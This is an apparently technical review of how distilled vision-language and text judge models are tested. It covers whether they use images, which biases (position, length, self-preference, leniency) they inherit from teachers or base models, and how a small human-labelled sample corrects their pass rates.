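*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models as vision-language judges, including LLaVA-Critic and Prometheus-Vision, on 1,804 samples. Each model scored the same answer from 1 to 10 before and after changes to the question or image.

The researchers made five changes that should lower the score: replacing the image with a black one, deleting the question, doing both, using a question from another sample, and using an image from another sample. Four other changes should not affect the score, such as adding a caption of the image to the question or altering the image without changing its meaning.

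For the first five changes, the measure is the share of the available points that the judge takes away:

$$\frac{\max(y-y',\,0)}{y-1}$$

where y is the original score and y′ the new one. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8 = 0.5. The table gives averages, and higher is better.

| Judge | Black image | Wrong image | No question | Wrong question | No question, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.266 | 0.958 | 0.420 |
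| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.121 | 0.989 | 0.373 |
| Prometheus-Vision-13B | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.340 | 0.890 | 0.362 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 0.336 | 0.622 | 0.266 | 1.000 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.211 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.278 | 0.982 | 0.988 |

At these rates, LLaVA-Critic-7B would lower a score of 9 to about 1.3 when given the wrong question, but only to 5.4 when given the wrong image and 7.1 when given a black one. This suggests that the judge mainly checks whether the answer fits the question, which it can do from the text. Some of the drop for the black image may also come from instability, since harmless changes to the image moved this judge's scores by an average of 13% of the largest possible change.

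These results don't show that distillation caused the problem, because the researchers didn't test the students' base models or GPT-4o. GPT-5.1, a general commercial model, reacts about as weakly as the students to missing and wrong images. Gemini 3 Pro reacts strongly to them, so developers should run this test on a potential teacher before collecting labels.

A judge may also have no sensible way to score an answer about a black image. The researchers therefore repeated the test with three judges, giving them the option to decline. LLaVA-Critic-7B declined only 6.5% of the samples. Prompting it to inspect the question, image and answer in turn raised its average over all nine changes only from 0.647 to 0.653.

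### Irrelevant images that change verdicts

A judge's verdict can also depend on an image it should ignore. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen vision-language models how literally a sentence uses a phrase such as "kicked the bucket". The models chose one of four labels, from fully figurative to fully literal. Each of the 200 sentences appeared without an image, with a picture of the phrase's intended meaning, and with a picture of the opposite meaning. The main prompts told the models to ignore the picture.

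Adding the matching picture changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding the misleading one changed 19.4%. For comparison, deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6%. Smaller models were often less stable. Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed about 30% of its labels when it received a picture, while GPT-5.2 changed about 10%.

The changes mostly didn't follow what the pictures showed. When the two pictures led to different labels, the label moved towards the meaning in the misleading picture only 37% of the time. Agreement with people barely changed: it was 54.4% without a picture, 53.7% with the matching one and 54.7% with the misleading one. New errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy didn't reflect how often the labels changed.

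None of the thirteen models was a distilled judge. Both pictures related to the phrase, so an unrelated picture might have a different effect. Even so, a changed verdict in an image-swap test doesn't prove that the judge used the content of the new image, because merely having an image in the prompt can change the verdict.

### When the judge can't see the edit

An unchanged verdict is just as easy to misread. Suppose a text contains the false claim that the blue bar in a chart is the tallest, and a researcher edits the chart to make the claim true. A judge that uses the image should now accept the claim, but a small model may fail to detect the change. Its verdict will then stay the same, as it would if the model ignored the chart.

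*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) states this objection mathematically. Its grounding score G is the share of verdicts that change after such an edit, minus N, the share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image. If a judge's verdict depends on the image only through the edited fact, the verdict can't change unless the judge's reading of that fact changes, so G is limited by how noticeable the edit is.

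Their control leaves the image unedited. The judge scores a correct text and a version with one false visual claim, and the detection rate D is how often the correct text scores higher. If the two texts are equally plausible without the image, a judge that ignores it can't exceed 50%. Under further assumptions, including that a misreading never happens to match the false claim, the results also show how often the judge loses track of a fact because of the edit:

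$$\pi_1-\pi_2 = D-G-N$$

Here π₁ is the share of facts that the judge reads correctly in the original images, and π₂ is the share in the edited ones. On charts, VisualPRM-8B, a judge trained to score the steps of a reasoning text, has D = 0.69, G = 0.54 and N = 0. By this calculation, it reads 69% of the facts correctly in the original charts and 54% in the edited ones.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 242 items from four datasets. These are averages over the datasets for five of them:

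| Judge | Detection rate | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 0.48 | −0.01 |

VisualPRM-8B, the only specially trained judge among the nine, came second on both measures. A small trained judge can evidently use the image, although the test task, finding a wrong step in a reasoning text, is close to what VisualPRM-8B was trained to do. The test includes LLaVA-Critic's base model and main teacher, but not LLaVA-Critic itself.

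The researchers report six cases in which a judge's grounding score on a dataset was below 0.20 but its detection rate was above 50%, and they call these certified false alarms. That label seems too strong for four of them, where detection was only 51% to 58% on 16 to 104 items and could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about images. It detected 71% of the false claims in 104 items but had a grounding score of 0.19.

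In the paper, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every false claim in 22 questions about maps but had a grounding score of zero. Its average raw score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edit, but individual scores rarely crossed the cut-off between accepting and rejecting the text, so its verdicts hardly changed. The judge was using the image, as the researchers argue, but the cut-off explains the zero better than an inability to detect the edit does.

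A judge with a high detection rate must use the image at least some of the time, but it may still follow a text cue when the two conflict. The audit found such a cue on one dataset, where three of four open judges scored correct texts that concluded "yes" at about 7 to 9 out of 10, but equally correct texts that concluded "no" at only 3 to 5.

The objection also does little to explain the weak reactions to black images in *MM-JudgeBias*, because a small model that may miss a slightly taller bar should still be able to tell a photograph from a black rectangle.

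### Telling the explanations apart

A developer who tests a student with edited images should first check that the student can detect the edits. They can ask it about the fact each edit changes, for example "Which bar is tallest?", and keep only the items it answers correctly for both the original and the edited image. If fine-tuning has left the student unable to answer ordinary questions, its base model can answer instead, though the base model may now be better or worse than the student at detecting the edits.

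The developer then edits that one fact in the image, leaves the answer alone, and compares the student's verdicts and raw scores. The developer also re-encodes each image without changing its content, to measure how often verdicts change for no good reason. Suppose the student can read the fact in both versions of 120 out of 200 images. On those 120, its verdict follows the edit 66 times and changes after re-encoding 6 times, a difference of 50 percentage points. On all 200, the counts are 70 and 10, a difference of 30 points, but this figure mixes poor vision with reliance on text because it includes images where the student can't read the fact.

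| Student reads the edited fact | Verdict follows the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It uses the image for this fact |
| Yes | No | A text cue outweighs the image, or a cut-off hides a change in the score |
| No | No | It can't see the edit, so the test says nothing about text cues |
| No | Yes | It reacts to traces of the editing or to any change in the image |

Removing the image measures how well the text alone predicts the labels. A stricter version is to train a second student on the same labels without images, as Li and colleagues did. If the second student does nearly as well as the first, ordinary test accuracy can't show whether the first uses the image. The pairs that the text-only student gets wrong make a better test set.

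Testing a judge with blank images can also be misleading. In Khanbayov and Kurban's audit, the four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank but only 57% when it came from another item. For the four open general-purpose models, the figures were 24% and 41%. A judge that changes many verdicts when the image is blank may therefore only be detecting that it is blank.

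Swapping in another real image avoids this problem, but the replacement has to make the answer wrong. It should also resemble the original. If a photograph of a dog replaces a bar chart, the judge can reject the answer just by noticing that the image isn't a chart, so another bar chart with different values is a much better test.

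## Which biases the student inherits and which it acquires

A student that favours long answers may have learned this from its teacher, kept it from its base model, or picked it up from the training examples. A new teacher fixes the bias only in the first case, while the other two call for a different base model or different examples.

### Four biases and how to measure them

**Position bias** is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It is measured by showing each pair of answers in both orders. *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of answers written to help blind and low-vision people, tested seven vision-language judges this way. In each pair, one answer was good and the other contained a planted error. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the second answer in both orders on 50.5% of pairs and the first in both orders on 2.3%, which is a strong bias.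 For the open model Youtu-VL-4B, the figures were 19.3% and 21.3%. Random choices would give 25% for each, so this judge is inconsistent but hardly favours either position. Counting only how often the verdict changes, as Laskar and colleagues did for ChartJudge-2B, does not distinguish position bias from this kind of inconsistency.

**Length bias** is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. Zhao and colleagues padded good answers with redundant text and paired each with its original. MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the padded version in both presentation orders on 80.3% of pairs, and GPT-5.4 did so on 2.9%. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) pairs correct short answers with wrong long ones, and the reverse, so a judge that always picks the longer answer fails half of the test. A third method compares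 the judge's preference for longer answers with people's, because people may have good reasons to like them. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for text judges, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less.

**Self-preference** is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because quality also affects the judge's choices. GPT-5.4 chose its own answer over the benchmark's reference answer on 94.2% of Zhao and colleagues' pairs, but it was also the most accurate judge they tested, and its answers may often have been better. Separating preference from quality requires several judges and several answering models.

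**Lenient scoring** means giving higher scores, or accepting more answers, than people would. For scores, it is measured as the average difference from human scores. *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) measures it for correct-or-incorrect verdicts. This text-only study, unrelated to the chart paper with the same short title, assumes that a judge reaches the right verdict with some probability and otherwise answers "correct" at a fixed rate, which is its leniency. That rate is 0.69 for GPT-4 and 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B, a judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts, so at least in this case the student didn't inherit its teacher's leniency.

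These biases overlap. A model that writes long answers and prefers long answers will seem to prefer its own, even if length is the only reason. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore excludes pairs whose rejected answer is more than twice as long as the chosen one from its tests for biases other than length.

### What would show inheritance

Testing only the student can't show where its bias came from. A developer has to run the same test on the teacher and the base model too, and preferably on a second student trained on a different teacher's labels for the same examples.

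The table uses invented results from 400 pairs of answers that people consider equally good but that differ in length. It gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picks the longer answer, so an unbiased model, such as Teacher U, scores 50.

| Source of the bias | Teacher T | Base model | Student of T | Student of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70 | 50 | 66 | 51 |
| Base model | 50 | 70 | 66 | 67 |
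| Training examples | 50 | 50 | 66 | 65 |
| Training examples, with a biased teacher | 70 | 50 | 66 | 65 |

The student of T scores 66 in every row. In the last row, T's labels can't be the main cause of its student's bias, because the student of the unbiased teacher has nearly the same bias. This can happen when the better answers in the training set are usually longer. Without the last column, this case would look like inheritance, because T is biased and the base model isn't.

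A student's bias can also come from more than one source. If the base model scored 50%, the student of U 58% and the student of T 66%, the examples and the teacher would each account for about 8 points. With 400 pairs, each percentage has a standard error of up to 2.5 points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points between two students could be chance.

ChartJudge-2B's length bias rose above its base model's during training. There is no teacher figure or second student to compare it with, so the increase could fit any row of the table except the second.

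Position bias is the easiest of the four to keep out of the labels. *JudgeLM* (2023) reports that GPT-4's verdicts contain it, and adds training examples with the answers swapped. Suppose a teacher picks the first answer in 60 of 100 equally good pairs. If the developer adds a copy of each example with the answers and verdict swapped, each position wins in 100 of the 200 examples. Shuffling the answers before the teacher sees them doesn't achieve this, because the teacher will still pick the first answer too often. Swapping doesn't remove length bias, because a longer answer that wins in the original also wins in the copy.

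### Biases that come with the base model

The clearest evidence that a judge inherits biases from its base model comes from text-only judges with scoring heads. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained such judges from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same human or AI preferences and the same settings for both. They then had each judge score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

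The Llama judges ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma judges did, and words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The untrained models differed in the same way. The gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training on about 77,000 pairs, then persisted. In other runs, training on about 100,000 pairs removed most of the gap, but judges built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma judges.

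Some distilled judges, such as ChartJudge-2B, train on far fewer examples (under 10,000 in its case). But one-word answers are very different from judgments of images, and a preference that the training labels address directly, such as one for length, might disappear faster than one they rarely address.

A vision-language base model may have a length bias that its prospective teacher lacks. In *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain the hidden joke or point of 1,000 short videos. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, which had not been specially trained for judging, each scored the explanations against ones written by people. Over 9,000 explanations, the open judge's scores rose slightly with length (a Spearman correlation of 0.14), while Gemini's fell slightly (−0.16).

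The effect was large for MiniCPM-o-2.6, which wrote 321 words on average, compared with 24 to 70 for the other systems. The open judge gave it 8.16 out of 12 and ranked it fourth of nine entries, including the human explanations, while Gemini gave it 0.74 and ranked it last. The open judge was also more lenient overall, accepting 62.0% of all explanations compared with Gemini's 36.8%.

If a developer distilled Gemini into this open model and the student still rewarded length, testing the student alone might lead them to attribute the bias to Gemini. Wang and colleagues didn't train a student, so their experiment can't show whether the preference would persist after distillation. A 30-billion-parameter model is also larger than most of the judges discussed here. Correlation with length is an imperfect measure of length bias, because long explanations may differ in quality from short ones.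 Gemini's negative correlation could reflect a bias against length or just the poor quality of MiniCPM-o-2.6's answers.

### A student that favours its teacher's answers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, come close to the full test for inheritance, though with text-only judges. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the same answer pairs with verdicts and rationales from three different teachers. Their bias test contains pairs in which another model wrote the better answer and GPT-4, instructed to go off topic or include errors, wrote the worse one. The table gives accuracy in percent on this test and on ordinary MT-Bench pairs.

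| Judge | MT-Bench | Worse answer by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (base model) | 57.1 | 32.2 |
| Student of GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 26.9 |
| Student of Qwen2.5-7B | 71.5 | 36.0 |
| Student of GPT-4 | 70.0 | 18.2 |

The three students are about equally accurate on ordinary pairs, but GPT-4's student does far worse when GPT-4 wrote the bad answer. On those pairs, it scores 14 points below the base model, while Qwen's student scores 4 points above the base model. All three students have the same base model and examples, so the difference has to come from what the teachers wrote.

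The base model, however, already chose GPT-4's bad answer in 68% of pairs, so much of the problem existed before training. Liu and colleagues also don't report GPT-4's own result on this test. Because GPT-4 wrote all the bad answers, a student that favors polished, detailed writing in general would fail the same way as one that favors GPT-4's writing in particular. Testing the student on bad answers from another strong model would distinguish these two biases.

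To test whether the preference is passed on through verdicts or rationales, Liu and colleagues kept only the examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict. GPT-4's student still did worse than GPT-3.5's, by 5.0 points compared with 8.7 without the filter. On a second training set, the gap was 7.3 points with the filter and 6.1 without it. Rationales alone can evidently pass on the preference. Liu and colleagues conclude that verdicts contribute too, but only the first training set supports this.

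In the training examples inspected, GPT-4's rationales often praised depth and extensive citations, which are typical of its own answers. Its student favoured vivid answers that showed depth of knowledge, even when they were off topic. The student can learn this preference by associating such features with praise, without having to recognise GPT-4.

### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour other models that learned from its outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested this with text models. They describe three ways in which the model that writes training data can be related to the judge:

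- It is the same model.
- One inherited from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- Both belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the resulting models against each other on two benchmarks of general questions.

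The preference leakage score measures how much more often each judge picks the model trained on its own answers than the other judge does. Suppose GPT-4o picks its own trainee over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's trainee in 40%. GPT-4o's 60% is 20% above the two judges' average of 50%. Gemini picks its own trainee in 60% of comparisons and GPT-4o picks it in 40%, which also gives 20%, so the score is 20%. If judges and trainees are evenly matched like this, the score equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' verdicts.

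| Judges compared | Mistral-7B trainees | Qwen2.5-14B trainees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effects are large for any pair that includes Gemini, but the score doesn't show which judge is responsible. If GPT-4o split its verdicts 50–50 while Gemini preferred its own trainee 70% of the time, the score would still be about 21%. The near-zero scores are also ambiguous, because GPT-4o and Llama may both be unbiased or may share a bias toward the same trainee.

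Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the data writer, using the Mistral-7B trainees of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related version | 8.9% |
| Same family, more distant version | 2.8% |

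Most of the preference remains after an extra round of distillation. In the inheritance tests, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o wrote the training data for another Mistral model, and the judge wrote none of that data. Belonging to the same model family matters much less. Another text-only study, *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), found no sign that DeepSeek v3.2, compared with a Gemini judge, favored a DeepSeek model's outputs over those of other models.

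The judges apparently respond to style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges were little better than chance at identifying their own trainees' answers, but a small text classifier told the three trainees apart 82.4% of the time.

The training method also matters. The score was only 5.2% when the student learned from the judges' preferences between answers instead of imitating their answers.

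### How a student judge could bring this into a leaderboard

If GPT-4o labels the training pairs for a small judge built on Qwen, and its verdicts and rationales favor its own style, the judge can learn to favor that style too. When a leaderboard uses a judge with this bias to compare two equally good models, one of which learned to describe images from GPT-4o's captions, that model will score higher. A reader checking the leaderboard for conflicts of interest would find none, because it lists a Qwen judge and no OpenAI model.

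Each link in this chain has some support, but these experiments don't test the whole chain. Li and colleagues define inheritance to include judges trained on the data writer's outputs, but they tested only the reverse case, where the writer learned from the judge. Liu and colleagues tested a distilled judge on its teacher's own answers, not on answers from other models that the teacher had helped train. Both studies used only text.

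Li and colleagues' evidence from a real leaderboard is thin. They compared model rankings on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model is the judge, with those on LMArena, where people vote. Three versions of Vicuna, an open model trained on ChatGPT conversations, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with the GPT-4 judge. Three related models are too few to establish a trend, and other differences between the leaderboards could easily move a model by one place.

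A direct test would need an unrelated judge for comparison. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) uses this design to check whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's data. It flags a bias only if the preference is stronger than a control judge's and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. The same design would work with a distilled judge in Claude's place.

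### Vision-language models judging each other

Self-preference is well documented with images. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 vision-language models caption 4,500 photographs and then score every caption, with and without human-written reference captions. This produced about 1.3 million scores.

The researchers arranged the average scores in a grid of captioning models and judges. They standardised each judge's scores to remove differences in leniency, then standardised the scores each captioning model received to remove differences in quality. A positive value on the diagonal means a model rates its own captions higher than the other judges do.

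All 12 diagonal values were positive in both settings. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest, at about 3.0, and GPT-4o had one of the lowest, at 0.55 with references and 1.08 without. These values are in standard deviations across the 12 judges, so they don't measure how many points a model adds to its own captions. The highest possible value is √11, or about 3.3, and a judge gets close to it whenever it is the only one to disagree, even by a small amount. InternVL2.5-8B was clearly the outlier in judging its own captions, but the number of points it added could still be small.

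LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse some of its components or training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 favoured each other, but the companies don't disclose enough about the models' training for outsiders to explain why.

None of the 12 models was a distilled judge, but they include LLaVA-Critic's main teacher, GPT-4o, and its base model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. Without references, self-preference was 1.83 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B and 1.08 for GPT-4o. If LLaVA-Critic favoured LLaVA-OneVision's captions, it probably inherited that bias from its base model.

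Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, measured the bonus in percentage points. Eleven open vision-language models answered questions about images, and each model then graded all the answers as right or wrong against a reference. The bonus is what remains after removing the quality of the answering model and the leniency of the judge:

$$\text{bonus} = s_{ij} - \bar{s}_{i} - \bar{s}_{j} + \bar{s}$$

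where s_ij is the share of model i's answers that judge j accepts, the next two terms are the averages for that model and that judge, and the last is the average over everything. Suppose a model's answers pass 40% of the time on average, a judge accepts 60% of all answers, and the overall average is 50%. The judge should then accept 50% of that model's answers. If it accepts 60%, the bonus is 10 points.

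All 11 models favoured their own work, by 2.6 points on average. The bonus was 12.9 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the weakest model, and 0.5 for Ministral-3-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score was about 30 points below the strongest model's, so grading its own work would close more than 40% of that gap.

A weak model gives more wrong answers, and it may accept them as a judge because it repeats the same mistakes, not because of taste. Fine-tuning on a good teacher's verdicts might correct some of those mistakes, but a student that still misses the visual details its base model missed will probably keep accepting the same wrong answers. The choice of judge affected absolute scores much more than self-preference did, because judges varied widely in leniency, accepting between 40% and 72% of answers.

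### Can hidden traits pass through labels?

A student may also pick up traits unrelated to the content of its training data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a model instructed to love a certain animal wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers started to name the same animal as its favourite.

The effect is much weaker when teacher and student have different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found transfer through numbers largely requires a shared base model, although later work found some transfer without one. In the paper's own test, a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A student with the same base model, trained on them, named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama-3.1-8B student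 did so in a few percent, up from none. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found a similar difference for a skill, letter counting. Training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved letter counting in a student with the same base model, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

A judge can also pass on traits through its verdicts alone. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B write number sequences, and a copy instructed to love cats chose the best and worst of every five. Training the neutral model on these choices raised its preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and reversing the choices lowered it by 7.9. The judge wrote nothing for the neutral model to imitate. However, it chose by calculating how much the cat instruction changed the probability of each sequence,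 which is a much more sensitive signal than an ordinary written verdict.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used a judge's scores as rewards to train models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. When the judge and the trained model shared a base, they detected transfer in 17 of 46 usable settings. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%. When the judge came from another model family, they detected no transfer.

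These results are mostly reassuring for distilling a commercial judge into an open model, because the two almost never share a base model. But the models trained in these experiments answered questions rather than judging, so the evidence is indirect. Rationales are also riskier than bare verdicts. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which hidden traits passed between model families through ordinary prose. For text judges, Chiang and colleagues recommend retraining a fresh copy of the base model on rationales from the first student. If a developer does this, the two students share a base model, so a trait that the first acquired could pass more easily to the second.

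For most developers, hidden signals matter less than visible ones. For example, a Mistral student learned to prefer GPT-4-style answers partly from rationales that anyone could read.

### Separate models for writing, labelling and evaluating

Developers often use different models to write the answers, label them and evaluate the student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of small text models, goes further by using three judges from companies that made neither the teacher nor the student. The judges grade against the source article, because grading against the teacher's answer would reward the student for imitating the teacher.

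Having GPT-4o label only answers it didn't write prevents it from favouring its own. Using a panel of judges also helps. When Koyama and colleagues combined five vision-language judges, self-preference was 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone, and agreement with people stayed about the same.

But models with different names aren't necessarily independent. In the chart study, one of the two evaluators had learned mainly from the other's labels. Li and colleagues' near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama may also mean that replacing one with the other would leave any favouritism in place. When Liu and colleagues mixed GPT-3.5's labels with GPT-4's, accuracy on GPT-4's bad answers rose only from 18.2% to 19.4%. Mixing in labels from Qwen2.5-7B raised it to 33.5%.

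Even when the answers come from models unrelated to the teacher, the labels contain the teacher's own errors, and a student that imitates the teacher learns the systematic ones. Suppose that in 20 of 100 pairs the longer answer is worse, and the teacher wrongly picks it in 12 of them. A student that copies these verdicts is right on 88 pairs. An independent evaluator with no length bias would disagree with the student on the other 12 and reveal the problem, but an evaluator that makes the same 12 mistakes would agree on all 100 pairs and miss it.

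An evaluator from another company may miss the student's length bias because it has the same bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. The judges in that study also favoured the first answer, on average, for every criterion. Lee and colleagues also found that vision-language judges from many developers were sensitive to order and length.

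## How to test a distilled judge and correct its errors

Human labels can reveal a mistake that the student, its teacher and an outside evaluator all make. They are also the most expensive part of a test, so developers should plan their comparisons before paying for labels.

### A test plan

People first judge a few hundred items from each kind of evaluation the student will be used for, and the developer runs the teacher, the base model and the student on all of them. To measure the effect of unfamiliar material, the developer also trains four more students, each without one answer format, one criterion, one subject or one family of answering models in its training data. Other examples replace the omitted ones to keep the training set the same size. The developer then compares each of these students with the full student on the same test. A new benchmark would be less informative, because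 its items may be harder as well as unfamiliar.

The table gives invented results, as accuracy in percent on 400 human-labelled items per row, without ties.

| Left out of training | Base model | Reduced student | Full student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise format | 56 | 55 | 77 | 81 |
| Factual accuracy as a criterion | 58 | 49 | 66 | 79 |
| Charts | 54 | 63 | 65 | 80 |
| Answers from one model family | 59 | 75 | 70 | 69 |

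The training data has to include the pairwise format, since without it the student is no better than its base model. A student trained without factual-accuracy examples does worse than the base model on that criterion, so it may be applying an overall preference. Adding those examples recovers 17 points but still leaves the student 13 points below its teacher. The developer should check how often the training labels differ between criteria.

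On charts, extra examples add only 2 points although the teacher reaches 80%, so the student probably needs a base model that reads charts better. The errors in the last row seem to come from the teacher's labels, because the student judged this family's answers more accurately before it trained on those labels. The teacher may favour that family's style, so a different teacher should label those answers.

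A difference of 2 points on 400 items could be chance. Suppose that on 60 of the chart items, one student is right and the other is wrong, with the full student right on 34 and the reduced one on 26. The standard error of the difference is then √(60 − 8²/400)/400, or 1.9 points, about as large as the difference.

At least two people should judge some of the items, to show how well people agree with each other. On ImagenHub, a benchmark of edited images, Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.418 between human raters and 0.409 between GPT-5 and people. GPT-5's correlation is low, but it is close to the correlation between human raters. The same items can also be used for image-swap tests and tests for inherited bias.

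### Correcting a pass rate with 200 human labels

Suppose a student passes 70% of 10,000 outputs. People label a random 200 of them and pass 120, or 60%. The student passes 136 of the same 200, or 68%. The student is 8 percentage points too lenient on this sample, so subtracting 8 points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 62%.

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it as

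$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

where p̂ is the student's overall pass rate, m is the number of human labels, and Ŷ_j and Y_j are the student's and the human verdicts on output j, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Strictly, p̂ should leave out the 200 labelled outputs, but that only changes it from 70.00% to 70.04%.

The uncertainty depends on how often the student and the human raters disagree. Suppose the student passes 20 outputs that people fail and fails 4 that people pass. The differences Ŷ − Y then have a variance of 24/200 − 0.08² = 0.1136, and the standard error of the corrected rate is

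$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.1136}{200}} = 0.024$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on either side of the estimate, from 57% to 67%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels, so running the student on a million outputs would barely narrow the interval. Having people label 800 outputs instead of 200 would roughly halve it.

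The 200 human labels alone would give 60% plus or minus 6.8 points, so adding the student's verdicts narrows the interval here. If the student instead made 56 false passes and 40 false failures, the correction would still be 8 points, but the interval would widen to plus or minus 9.6 points, making the estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone.

A tuned version called PPI++ avoids most of this risk by giving the student's verdicts a weight λ:

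$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{lab}})$$

Ȳ is the human pass rate on the labelled sample, and p̂_lab is the student's pass rate on the same sample. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. In the example with 24 disagreements, the best weight is about 0.77, which gives 61.5% plus or minus 4.5 points. With 96 disagreements, the best weight is close to 0.

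How much the student's verdicts are worth depends on ρ, their correlation with human verdicts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

In the first example ρ² is 0.57, so 200 human labels plus the student are equivalent to about 450 human labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. Some distilled judges fall below 0.2. LLaVA-Critic-7B, for example, has a correlation of 0.314 with human scores on unfamiliar prompts, so its ρ² is about 0.1. With that judge, 200 human labels would be equivalent to only about 220.

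A judge's scores still need the correction even when it agrees well with people. Arawjo simulated a biased judge scoring two equally good systems, and ordinary tests on the raw scores often found a difference between them. On rating scales, these false findings were most common when agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 to 0.90, a range conventionally called almost perfect. This is probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when the scores contain little random noise. With pass-or-fail verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, the tests still found a false difference about 37% of the time in one setting, compared with the intended 5%.

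### When the correction fails

The 200 outputs must be a random sample of the 10,000. If the developer picks the outputs that are hardest for the student to judge, the sample overstates the student's error rate. Arawjo also warns against using the same labelled outputs to improve the judge and then to make the correction. Even rewording the prompt after looking at a few disagreements makes the student look more accurate on those outputs than it is on the rest.

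The correction can also be unreliable when the human sample is small. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system under test and reports no corrected results below 15. If the student matches people on all 30, the method treats it as perfect, although its true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. The correction also assumes the human labels are right, so it can't remove a bias that the raters share. And because it corrects only the average, the developer still doesn't know which of the student's 7,000 passes are wrong.

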